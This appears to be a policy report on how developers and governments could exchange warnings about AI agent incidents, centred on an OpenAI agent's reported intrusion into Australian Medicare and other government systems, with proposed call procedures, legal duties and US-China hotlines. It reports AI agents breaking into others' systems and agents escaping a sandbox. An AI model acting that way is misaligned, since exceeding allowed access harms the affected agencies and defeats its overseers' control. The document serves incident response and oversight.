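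The grades may understate or overstate how ready a country is. The researchers counted only rules and channels that mention AI, so a country whose ordinary cyber team would handle an AI incident well could still score badly. They also could not count secret arrangements. On the other hand, a single exercise in 2024 can help a country get an A even if nobody there would answer an emergency call today. The World Internet Conference recommends specialist contacts in each country, with agreed deadlines for responding. Calling those contacts unannounced in the middle of the night would be a simple way to check the grades.

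### Redesigning the Medicare warning

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tips, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable, according to the Greek news site Dnews (2026). The breach should have been easy to report across a border, because the two governments are allies, OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and the intrusion was over.

OpenAI should have sent the warning to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, and to Services Australia at the same time. ASD runs a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI could have rung, but ASD did not hear from Services Australia until five days after the email. Information Age reports that Services Australia has its own 24-hour security operations centre, so staff were probably on duty when the email arrived but not monitoring that inbox.

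A national contact was also needed because Services Australia was not the only target. Cyprus Mail quotes OpenAI as saying it had found activity involving several Australian government websites and services. Dnews names Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau among those possibly affected. ASD could have warned these agencies at once, but Services Australia had no particular reason to.

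With a response centre in each country, the warning could have worked like this:

1. OpenAI phones ASD and Services Australia and tells them that its model has broken in, when it did so and which files it touched. It sends the American centre a copy.
2. ASD rings back on a listed number to confirm the caller. It forwards the warning, marked Amber, to the other agencies the agent may have visited.
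3. Services Australia saves its logs and closes the hole.
4. ASD briefs ministers and Australia's AI Safety Institute the same day. The institute asks CAISI, its American counterpart, what it knows about the model.
5. If nobody in Australia has acknowledged the warning within two hours, the American centre calls ASD itself.

OpenAI should make the first call because it knows the most, and a message that went through Washington first would lose time.

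The duty to call should rest mainly on the law of the developer's home country, with the law of the victim's country as a backstop. Australia could impose the duty on any developer that sells there, and its government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, but a foreign developer with no Australian business could ignore the rule. American law would reach every American developer wherever its agents did harm. Congress may need persuading to protect foreign victims, and the best argument is that American hospitals will want the same warning from developers in other countries.

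The deadline could be 24 hours after the developer has good reason to believe its model has entered someone else's system. The rule should also cover public announcements, since the documents tabled in parliament show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The developer and the government could agree on an announcement date, with a limit on how long either can delay it.

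### Secrets and rivals

Allies may still be unable to share a warning if it rests on classified information. Intelligence agencies partly solve this with a "tear line", a short version of a secret report that leaves out how they learned the facts. Victims can do a lot with the short version, because they mainly need to know which accounts to close and which servers to block. Victims that want proof before they disconnect something important will be harder to persuade.

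Governments and developers may also fear that a report will reveal what their models can do. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from both American and Chinese developers, argues that rivals often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. The exception is large for incident reports, because an account of how an agent escaped may contain exactly the information a rival wants.

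A first warning can leave out that description. Hugging Face could have blocked the July agents with a list of their accounts and servers, without knowing which model they ran on or how they had left the sandbox.

American and Chinese officials may not believe a warning from the other country. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect that the attack was deliberate and that calling it an accident was an excuse. The caller could offer some evidence by announcing the minute at which it would stop the agent, so that the power company could watch the activity end. This would show that the caller controlled the agent, but not that the damage was accidental. Logs might later show whether it was, if either side were willing to share them.

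The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. A modest version of the channel, in which technical staff on each side exchange a test message every day, could still work within those limits. Refusing a minister's call sends a political signal, but neither side would gain much by ignoring a daily test. If a test were missed, both sides would know before an emergency that the line needed attention.
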